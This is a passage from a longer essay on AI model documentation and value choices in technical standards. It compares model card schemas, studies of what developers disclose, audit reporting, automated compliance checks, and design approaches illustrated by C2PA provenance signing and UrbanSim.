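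The proposed card has nine sections. They cover the model's basic details, its intended uses, its training data, its test data, the groups and conditions that might affect performance, the measures of performance, the results, ethical considerations, and caveats.

Mitchell and colleagues openly set out to "standardize ethical practice and reporting", so the model card's aim was never neutral. Their proposal is more even-handed about types of error. People who run a surveillance system want few missed matches, while the people under surveillance want few false matches. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that developers list every error rate and explain which ones they prioritised.

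One of the sample cards describes a real classifier from Perspective API, a Google service that scores online comments for "toxicity". The card gives results for each term, so readers can see that the first version performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian" and that the fifth did much better. It describes the labels used to train the classifier only as "crowdsourced", without mentioning who the workers were or how often they disagreed, although people differ a good deal over what counts as rude. Under the proposal, such details belong in a separate document about the dataset.

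Mitchell and colleagues conceded that a model card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty. They also doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards tightly enough to prevent misleading ones.

### From a document to a schema

A company choosing among thousands of models needs software to do the first sort, so several organisations have turned the model card, or parts of it, into a schema. On Hugging Face, a card is a text file with structured fields in a header, as Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains. CycloneDX and SPDX are formats for a software bill of materials, which lists the components of a program. CycloneDX has covered AI since June 2023. SPDX added 36 fields for AI and datasets through an open process, which *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) documents. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes a *Model Documentation Form*.

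| Format | Required | Optional | No field for | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face header | Nothing; developers can upload a model without a card | Language, licence, datasets, base model, test results, carbon emissions | Who labelled the data; objections | Anyone browsing the site, and its search filters |
| CycloneDX model card | Nothing in the card itself | Uses, limitations, results, ethical risks, effects on particular groups, energy | Who labelled the data; objections | Security and purchasing teams |
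| SPDX AI profile | Two statements about the licence | Limitations, energy, safety risk, use of sensitive personal data | Who labelled the data; objections | Legal and security teams |
| EU form | Nearly every item, though some accept "N/A" | Evidence of the model's authenticity, where available | Test results by group; objections | The AI Office, national authorities, and companies that build on the model |

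The SPDX rules require one statement of the licence that the model's makers declare and another of the licence that the record's author believes applies. SPDX's *AI* adds no other conformance rules. SPDX began as a way to track software licences, which probably explains why the rules focus on them. In *SPDX 3.0 AI Package*, an early version of the SPDX fields, the "limitation" field was optional and could contain at most one entry.

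A format's purpose influences what counts as the minimum it should record. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *Linee guida G7 12 maggio 2026 trasparenza componenti sistemi di IA* (2026) lists the minimum elements that the group's experts agreed a bill of materials for AI should contain, partly to help organisations manage security flaws. Employment lawyers would presumably have agreed on a different minimum. The guidance is voluntary, although Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that it could help companies meet some of their duties under the AI Act.

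Fields in different documents can also look comparable when they aren't. SPDX's *safetyRiskAssessment* field uses risk levels from an EU method for assessing consumer products, and its documentation warns that these differ from the categories in the AI Act. A buyer who searched SPDX records for "high" would not get a list of the systems that the Act treats as high-risk.

The EU form is by far the most demanding of the four, but it has no column for the public. Companies that build on a model automatically receive certain items, such as its intended uses. The AI Office has to request the others, either for itself or for national authorities, and it must state a legal basis and ask only for what is strictly necessary. If a firm builds recruitment software on another company's general-purpose model, the authorities can request the item on detecting bias in the training data. The firm does not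 receive that item, even though it has to avoid rejecting older applicants unfairly.

One argument for this secrecy is that developers would probably write less if their competitors could read the form. The public also gets a separate summary of the training data. Many models don't need a form, because the Code generally exempts open-source models unless they pose systemic risks, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*.

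### One card, field by field

CamemBERT is a public language model for French. Hugging Face's *Building a model card* reproduces these lines from its header:

```
language: fr
license: mit
datasets:
- oscar
```

Software can answer some questions from these lines and not others.

| Question | Answer from the header | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which language does the model handle? | French | Standard code |
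| May a company use it commercially? | Yes | The MIT licence has a standard name and known terms |
| Which dataset did it learn from? | Oscar | Hugging Face can link the name to the dataset's page |
| Did its makers start from another model? | Unknown | A field exists, but these lines don't include it |
| How much energy did training use? | Unknown | A field exists for carbon emissions, but these lines don't include it |
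| Who labelled or prepared the data? | Unknown | The relevant field belongs to dataset cards |
| Did anyone object to the model or its data? | Unknown | No field exists |

The missing base model entry for CamemBERT could mean that it has no base model or that nobody filled in the field. Software can't distinguish the two cases, just as a crawler can't determine why a website's owner has stated no preference. Allowing "none" as an answer would remove the ambiguity.

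A model card can include a figure for training energy only if somebody measured it or kept records from which to estimate it. If nobody did so during training, adding an energy field to the schema years later won't recover the number.

The question about labelling can be answered in a separate file, Hugging Face's dataset card, which has a field for the kind of people or software that produced the labels. projspec, a program that identifies types of project, treats this field as a sign that a card describes a dataset and not a model. A reader can follow the link from the model card to the dataset card, but will find the answer only if someone has filled it in. For a model like CamemBERT, which learns mostly by predicting missing words, the more important question is who chose and filtered the text.

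Objections to a model are harder to record in a field than its licence. A licence has a short name that means the same thing on every card, so software can sort by it. There is no agreed list of objections, and two developers would describe the same one differently. A developer also has little reason to publicise that a colleague argued against releasing the model. The prose below the header could include objections, but people would have to read the card to find them because a search filter wouldn't pick them up.

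### An ethical question in a box

The ethics section of the original model card consisted of open questions about whether the model would inform health or safety decisions, who might be harmed, and how likely and severe the harm would be. Developers who couldn't tell were to record that they had considered the matter and didn't know.

In the CycloneDX schema, an ethical consideration is an object with two text fields, the name of a risk and a strategy for mitigating it. Neither field is compulsory, so software that checks a card against the schema would accept this:

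```
"ethicalConsiderations": [ {} ]
```

The same software would reject an entry about energy that lacked a figure in kilowatt-hours. The designers could be strict about energy because it has a unit. The two boxes for ethics imply that an ethical problem is a risk the developer can remedy, so they don't suit the view that nobody should build a certain product, such as software that guesses people's sexuality from photographs. A critic could type that view into the first box but would have no mitigation strategy to put in the second.

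The shorter the answer a field allows, the more detail it leaves out. SPDX's *useSensitivePersonalInformation* field records the use of sensitive personal data as yes, no or no assertion. The answer would be "yes" both for a model trained on fingerprints that volunteers gave with full consent and for one trained on home addresses from a leaked database.

CycloneDX has fairness fields for a group at risk, the benefits and harms it can expect, and a mitigation strategy. The official example in CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards*, a card for a fictional text-to-speech model, lists non-native English speakers as a group at risk and warns that some accents may be less intelligible. Yet the card's only performance figure is a word error rate of 3.2 per cent for "General English", so a reader cannot tell how much worse the model may perform for that group.

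The schema had room for that number, because each result can name the "slice" of the data it covers. Developers can leave the slice out, and readers should then assume that the result covers everybody. The breakdown that was the main purpose of the 2018 proposal is therefore now optional. Bowker and Star's point that every category favours one point of view also applies to the choice of what to count. CycloneDX lists data labelling among the activities that use energy, so a card can state how much electricity the labelling used, but the schema has no field for the people who did it.

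### What developers fill in

The largest study of completed cards, *What's documented in AI?* (2024), is now dated. Liang, Rajani and colleagues collected all 74,970 models that were on Hugging Face in October 2022. About 43 per cent of the models (32,111) had a card, but these accounted for 90.5 per cent of downloads. The researchers used keywords to identify which sections the cards contained.

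| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Keyword matching can miss limitations that developers describe in unusual terms, but this is unlikely to explain a gap between 74 and 17 per cent. The gap was also growing, as training sections became more common and limitations and evaluation sections became rarer.

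Environmental impact was the only other section that became more common, because Hugging Face's own model-building tools had started filling it in automatically. Of the 639 sections on it, 542 matched the text these tools insert. Developers seem to have written the section themselves on only 97 cards, or 0.3 per cent of the total. These figures are not evidence that developers had become more concerned about the climate.

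Automation and usefulness probably also explain much of the pattern in the header. Hugging Face infers the task of many models from their files, and much of the software for uploading models adds other fields. Visitors can filter by licence, language or dataset, so a developer who leaves these blank may lose users. There is no filter for a candid account of a model's faults, and Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* only recommends that developers fill in as many sections as they can.

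Developers who do write about limitations may be protecting themselves. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89 per cent of the limitations sections included a disclaimer, such as a warning that the model wasn't for production use. Such warnings can be useful, but they also shift the blame to anyone who ignores them.

Liang and colleagues tested whether a good card brings a developer more users. One of them wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had short cards or none, spending about 40 minutes on each. They compared the models' downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models. For one batch of 16 models, downloads rose by 29 per cent, while those of the comparison group didn't change significantly. For the other 26, they rose by 2.2 per cent, against 2.4 per cent in the comparison group, though American Thanksgiving fell in the three weeks after the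 change and may have hidden an effect. Given these results, a developer can't count on a detailed card to increase downloads. Downloads are also an odd measure of a card's quality, since a good card should persuade some people not to use the model.

Newer evidence is more limited. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards and found that more than 90 described the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics. Roughly 60 listed unsuitable uses, and only about 20 covered interpretability, meaning how people can understand why the model gives a particular answer. These rates are much higher than in 2022, but a sample of 100 varied models isn't comparable with every card on the site, because most of those cards belong to models that hardly anyone downloads.

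Large companies don't necessarily do better. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers from Stanford and other universities, scores major developers out of 100 for what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though the researchers changed some of the questions, so the two averages aren't fully comparable. But IBM scored 95 in 2025, which suggests that a company can answer most of the questions if it wants to.

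The original template is also out of date. *EvalCards* (2025) points out that it predates today's general-purpose models and has no dedicated section for safety tests, although it has one on ethics. A developer could therefore complete all nine headings without reporting whether a model can help someone break into a computer network.

Optional fields in the Every Eval Ever database are often empty, as the missing temperature settings showed. Making fields compulsory would at least make developers enter something, but they might enter "unknown". Hugging Face's figures can't show whether compulsory fields would help, because the site doesn't have any. The EU form handles missing information better than most. A developer that can't estimate the energy used in training, because a supplier hasn't provided the data, may enter "N/A" but should also state what kind of information is missing, so that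 an official knows whom to ask next.

### Who did the testing

A card can report a score accurately and still omit what readers need to judge it. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) studied 20 evaluation reports on advanced models from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside testers. It gave each report 0, 1 or 2 points on each of nine subjects, based on how fully the report covered them. The points were only for reporting, so a report could earn full marks on outside review by disclosing that it had none and explaining why.

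| Subject | Average out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What the testers evaluated | 1.25 |
| How they did it | 1.15 |
| Who they were | 0.75 |
| What access and resources they had | 0.35 |
| How they were chosen and paid | 0.15 |

Seventeen of the 20 reports contained nothing about how the testers were chosen or paid, or about other possible conflicts of interest. Thirteen didn't describe the testers' access to the model. Without that information, "we found no dangerous abilities" could describe either a thorough search or a quick look.

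The reports best covered the technical subjects, for which AI researchers also have established habits. A field for funding would be easy to add, and medical journals added one long ago. But the table shows that without one, even the same company can be inconsistent. Four Google documents in the sample averaged between 0.56 and 1.44 points.

*Evaluation Cards* suggests that important context also goes missing because different readers need different parts of a report. It displays the same records differently for each type of reader, and found no earlier format that did so.

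### Duties as automatic checks

A card describes a model at one moment, but the system around the model can change. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that advises on credit and draws its answers from a collection of documents. Three weeks after the company assesses it, someone updates the documents, and the share of answers containing invented facts rises from 4 to 9 per cent. The card stays the same because the model hasn't changed.

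Their alternative is a set of 43 automated checks based on the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. One check compares a digital fingerprint of the documents with the one taken at the last assessment and requires a new assessment if they differ. Others run before the company releases an update and can stop the release.

To write such checks, programmers have to replace the Act's vague terms with numbers. The Act requires "appropriate levels" of robustness, so the company declares a pass mark for a set of simulated attacks and records its reasons. The Act also requires companies to examine data for "possible biases". The corresponding check sends the chatbot several versions of a request that differ only in a detail such as the customer's ethnicity, and compares eight features of the answers, including tone and hedging.

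Paul and Nandy tried the checks on two companies' systems. The checks found everything that experts had found in a manual audit, including three violations that could lead to penalties, and took about 75 per cent less labour. The result is promising, but it covers only two systems and was reported by the method's inventors.

Declaring the numbers is better than leaving them in an auditor's head because it makes them easier to dispute, but it doesn't make them neutral. Suppose one company declares that its system must resist 90 per cent of attacks, and it resists 91. A more ambitious company declares 95 per cent and achieves 94. The second system is safer but fails its check. Paul and Nandy limit this problem by setting a floor based on the state of the art, but somebody has to decide what the state of the art is.

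Some of the checks also test only whether a document exists. One verifies that the developer of the underlying model has published a machine-readable summary of its training data, but it can't verify that the summary is true. P3P's history suggests that when software checks only the form of answers, some of them will be careless or evasive.

### The case for common fields

The best defence of schemas is that they make information about models easier to search and check than prose does. With a schema, a hospital in Lyon that needs a French model with a permissive licence can find the candidates in seconds. If every developer described its licence in prose, the hospital would need a lawyer to read all the descriptions, and it would probably choose a famous company's model instead. Common fields therefore help small developers whose models would otherwise go unnoticed. They also help regulators,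 because an empty field is easier to notice than an omission in forty pages of text.

Defenders can add that nobody is limited to the original list of fields. CycloneDX rejects unrecognised fields in most parts of a card, but it provides a list where anyone can add names and values. For example, the standard model card had no field for a model's language, so the project registered an additional property that uses standard language codes, as CycloneDX documents. Registration is optional, so a trade union could publish its own property for the people who label data without anyone's permission.

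This freedom is worth having, but few purchasers would look for the union's property until many cards included it, which is the same obstacle a new PICS vocabulary would face. The language property was easier to introduce because developers want people to know which languages their models handle, whereas few are as keen to publicise what they paid their labellers.

Model cards often omit information even when the guidelines or schema include a place for it. Hugging Face's guidelines already included a section on limitations in 2022, but more than four-fifths of cards lacked one. CycloneDX has a place for results by group, but its own example doesn't use it for the group it identifies as at risk.

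That last choice suits the test of naming a decision, an alternative and someone who loses by the difference. The designers made the breakdown optional. They could have required developers either to report results for at least one relevant group or to state that they hadn't tested any. The present rule benefits developers who don't want to pay for such tests. People with less common accents lose, because buyers can't compare how well different models work for those speakers.

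The alternative also has drawbacks. Testing by race or sex requires data on both, and Mitchell and colleagues themselves warned that it isn't always clear how to label such data, or whether to. A student who uploads a small model for correcting French spelling may have neither the data nor the money to run the test. But if she were required to say that nobody ran it, she could do so with almost no effort, and a school would learn more from that statement than from an empty field.

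Someone must also be able to require an answer. The AI Office can demand one from the large developers it supervises. Hugging Face could refuse to host any model without a limitations section, but a fair number of developers would probably write "none".

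## What can designers do when a choice cannot be avoided?

The designers of a model card schema can't avoid deciding whether to require results for each group, but they can affect who makes such choices, who sees them and how hard they are to change later. They can do this in several ways, each of which has drawbacks.

### Leave room for conflict

Clark, Wroclawski and colleagues (2002) observe in *Tussle in Cyberspace* that people on the internet want incompatible things. Music lovers, for example, want to swap recordings, and rights holders want to stop them. Clark and colleagues call such a contest a "tussle" and advise engineers to design "a playing field, not the outcome". They expect the losers to break or work around a design that fixes the winner.

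"Tussle in Cyberspace" recommends separating whatever people fight over from everything else, even if the design becomes less efficient. The domain name system doesn't do this. Its names identify machines but also express trademarks, so trademark disputes disrupt the naming of machines. Google-Extended has a similar fault because it makes publishers allow or refuse training and grounding together.

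They also want every party to be able to express a choice. An email user can pick the server that sends her messages, perhaps because another one is unreliable. Her internet provider may respond by redirecting her messages to its own server, which the email protocols also allow.

With this approach, designers try to keep the content of the standard neutral by not specifying who should win. Clark and colleagues write that there is "no such thing as value-neutral design", and they don't claim that the approach has a neutral effect. For example, a tool that lets customers disguise what they are doing online shifts power from the provider to the customer.

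More choice also means more settings, which may burden inexperienced users. A choice has little effect if the other party has no reason to honour it. Internet protocols once offered senders a way to specify their data's route, but providers disliked it because they earned nothing from carrying traffic along routes customers had picked. Clark and colleagues suggest building payment into the design, as RSL does for publishers' pages.

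*Tussle in Cyberspace* argues from examples like these. It credits letting users choose their mail servers with encouraging innovation, but it doesn't test whether designs that follow its advice lead to different outcomes from those that don't.

### Let people add what is missing

Designers who can't foresee every need can let others extend the tool. Emails and web requests carry headers, lines with a name and a value, and software generally ignores any header it doesn't understand. Thomson and Pauly (2021), in *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms*, found no evidence of significant barriers to introducing new headers. Internet telephone calls are harder to extend because many pass through intermediary systems that don't ignore unfamiliar headers, so a new feature may have to wait until the operators update those systems.

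An extension rule can also stop working if nobody uses it. When a format hasn't changed for years, programmers may write software that fails when it receives something new. Some programs therefore send meaningless values at random, a practice called greasing, to expose such software early. The domain name system needed a more drastic step because some old servers couldn't handle its extension mechanism. Other operators worked around these servers until 2019, when they stopped doing so on a coordinated "flag day". This made extensions usable again, but a small number of sites became unreachable for most people.

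An email program that ignores a header it doesn't recognize still delivers the message, but a company whose program ignores an unrecognized term in an opt-out format such as AIPREF's can miss a refusal.

C2PA, the signed metadata format that might suit the orchid photographer, lets other groups add their own kinds of statement. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (Kaye and Dixon, 2025) reports that one group has added a way to answer separately on whether a work may be used to train generative and non-generative models. The mother with the family blog could therefore refuse to let her children's photographs be used to train face recognition software, though this will help her only if the software's makers look for her answer.

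Designers can instead keep control of additions and publish a procedure for requesting them. UrbanSim is software that projects the effects of transport and land-use plans over 20 to 30 years and presents them as figures called indicators. *Laying the Foundations for Public Participation and Value Advocacy* (Friedman, Borning and colleagues, 2008) describes how its developers invited an environmental group, a county government and an association of estate agents to request new indicators. The developers weighed gaps in their existing list, the organisations' concerns and the difficulty of the work. They rejected a simple majority vote because an issue such as wheelchair access can matter morally even if it affects few people.

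The procedure led the developers to add 13 indicators, including one for greenhouse gas emissions. Of the 41 earlier indicators, 23 concerned land use and real estate, and none measured environmental impact. Technical obstacles had previously kept some of the new indicators out, but Friedman and colleagues credit the requests with giving the work higher priority.

Extensions bring a tool's development closer to a neutral process, because people who weren't involved at the start can still influence the tool. But they don't give everyone an equal opportunity to do so. UrbanSim's developers chose which organisations to invite and preferred those that had already published their views.

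### Record claims without judging them

C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, records where a picture or video came from. A camera that supports it can store statements about a photograph, such as its time and location. The camera also computes a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the picture, and signs the record with a secret key. Editing software can add further signed records. A reader's software recomputes the hash, checks the signature and looks for the signer on a list of trusted parties.

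C2PA's records do not establish that a photograph is honest. A signed picture of a staged riot would pass every check. C2PA's explainer states that the records "do not provide value judgments" about whether the information in them is true. This neutrality is useful because people who disagree about whether a video is misleading can still agree on who signed it.

The format is less neutral about whose signature counts. According to Kaye and Dixon, Google Images displays the information only if the signature traces back to an authority on the trust list. In July 2025 they found very little public information about who managed that list or how applicants were tested. In one example from C2PA's design guidance, a step signed by an unknown party appears as an "untrusted edit". A photographer who uses a little-known free program could get that label for an honest crop.

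Some people can't easily sign. C2PA's own harms assessment, led by the human rights group WITNESS, lists possible barriers (C2PA, 2024). People with old phones may be unable to run the tools, and others may be unable to afford them. The tools may not be available in languages with small markets, and the makers of niche software may struggle to get onto the trust list.

Others can't sign safely. WITNESS (2021) wanted signing to remain optional and independent of identity, and did not want it to become an obligation for anyone who wants to be "trusted or visible" online. In July 2026 it published a report with seven scenarios of how things could go wrong. In one, quoted in Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, a documentary maker's editing software asks for her name during installation and, by default, attaches it to every file she exports. The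 setting to turn this off is in an advanced panel she has never opened. She sends a press freedom organisation a clip of managers confronting workers, believing she is anonymous, but the file includes her name. The report adds that a government could make journalists register their identities before signing anything, without changing the specification.

C2PA replies that its specifications are open and optional, and that free software libraries run on many kinds of device. Nobody has to include sensitive information, and since version 2.0 the standard statements can't contain explicit personal details. Creators can also remove some information before sharing a file. In its explainer, C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust unsigned media, and adds that it doesn't intend to create a two-tier system.

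This is a good defence of the specification's aim and text, but it doesn't address the worry about effects. C2PA can't stop a social network from ranking unsigned videos lower. Kaye and Dixon explain that removing information also has limits, because the file still shows that somebody removed something, and the record of edits has to stay. The option wouldn't help the documentary maker either, who doesn't know there is anything to remove.

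Technical changes might help some signers. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) explores methods for letting a photographer show that she works for a news agency without revealing, even to the agency, which photographer she is. The agency would then have no name to hand over if a government demanded one.

The specification has already changed once in the direction the critics wanted, when version 2.0 removed statements about identified people from the core text in January 2024. Kaye and Dixon link this partly to the aim of protecting creators at risk, though the drafters also wanted to separate information about how a file was made from information about who made it. A month later, a new group began work on identity as an extension. In the scenario, that extension carries the documentary maker's name. There is no evidence yet that fewer people are exposed as a result of the change.

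### State the values openly

*Value sensitive design* is a method for considering values throughout a technical project. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning divide it into three kinds of investigation. In the conceptual investigation, designers ask whom a system affects and which values are at stake. In the other two, they study how people respond to the system and examine which of its technical features support or hinder those values. They also consider "indirect stakeholders", people who never use a system but are affected by it, such as a protester in the background of a signed photograph.

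UrbanSim's developers used this method and named support for the democratic process among their values. C2PA has published something similar in its guiding principles, which name the users whose needs its specifications should balance, including human rights defenders, journalists in dangerous places, publishers, audiences and toolmakers. The specifications must respect these users' privacy concerns. People who merely appear in a picture aren't on the list, although a separate principle requires a review for threats to human rights. Because C2PA published the list, someone who thinks the protester deserves more protection can point to the omission.

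Designers who do this can no longer claim that their aim is neutral, but outsiders can compare the tool with its makers' stated intentions. The work is also slow and expensive. WITNESS held consultations in Nairobi, Bogotá, São Paulo and Bangkok for the assessment of C2PA's harms, which now covers 38 harms.

Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory (2025), in *Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards*, describe what WITNESS gained from taking part in C2PA since it began in 2021. WITNESS had helped write the principles, and its staff could later cite them in technical arguments as commitments everyone had accepted, instead of seeming to press their own preferences. This is believable, but it comes from participants, who don't identify any feature that C2PA dropped or changed as a result. They thought it was too early to tell whether C2PA would give real priority to preventing the harms. Much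 of the advice is in optional guidance, and they warn that companies could cite it as proof of having dealt with human rights.

### Show several measures side by side

When a single measure would favour one idea of a good result, designers can publish several measures. UrbanSim's developers gave each of the three organisations its own web pages to explain which indicators it considered important and how to read them. The environmental group emphasised sprawl, for example, while the estate agents emphasised housing supply. Separate technical pages defined every indicator. Friedman and colleagues compare this with Washington State's voter pamphlets, which print an official description of a proposal next to arguments for and against it.

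They tested the arrangement in 90-minute interviews with 20 Seattle residents.

| Share of participants who thought it... | One organisation's pages alone | Technical pages alone | Everything together |
|---|---|---|---|
| was useful for supporting diverse opinions | 37–68% | 85% | 100% |
| would be all right as the only information | 15–30% | 20% | 55% |
| would not unfairly discriminate | 10–25% | 35% | 55% |

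Participants clearly preferred the combination, but 55 per cent is only 11 people out of 20. Some of the others wanted a way for less organised groups to take part. The developers had expected people to see the technical pages as largely separate from advocacy, yet 71 per cent found them useful for advocating particular views. The study measured what a mostly well-educated group thought of a prototype, not how the prototype influenced a major public decision. It is evidence that presenting several perspectives can make a tool seem fairer, but not that it leads to a different road or housing plan.

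For AI tests, the same approach would mean reporting both the false positive rate and the predictive value of the bank's software, or publishing two scores for one model, as ARC Prize did. The report is then neutral between the measures it includes, though somebody still has to choose them. Readers have more work to do, and interested parties can quote whichever figure suits them. One of the Seattle participants expected a property developer and the neighbours opposing him to "fact pick" from the same system. The bank also still has to choose one setting for its software, although a regulator can make that choice more easily with both figures.

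### Does flexibility just move the choice?

The most serious objection to leaving a choice open is that whoever sets the defaults or has the most users will make it instead. Browser makers ended up deciding in all four W3C cases, beginning with PICS. Clark and colleagues partly foresaw this, since they expected other companies to sell preconfigured software to people who found the choices too complicated.

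Defenders can reply that a choice people can see and dispute is better than a hidden one. Publishers, for example, could see what they lost by staying out of Google's AI summaries, so they could object and the CMA could order a change. Clark and colleagues also observe that people sometimes choose differently in public than in secret.

The documentary maker's software, by contrast, shows its default only in a panel she has no reason to open, and by the time she discovers it, the file is abroad. Making a choice visible helps if the people affected learn of it before it takes effect, and if they, or a regulator acting for them, can change it. Clark and colleagues considered having firewalls and similar devices reveal the limits they impose, but admitted that without enforcement this would be only a courtesy.

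Designers should therefore sometimes make more of these decisions themselves. WITNESS has proposed an independent body that could recommend revoking the certificates of harmful C2PA tools, though this was still only a concept in June 2025. More narrowly, C2PA could certify only software that leaves out the user's name until she chooses to add it. This would favor her over media companies that want names attached, some of which regard identity as the most important sign that a file is trustworthy. But those companies could easily turn the setting on, whereas she can't take her name back from a file she has already sent.
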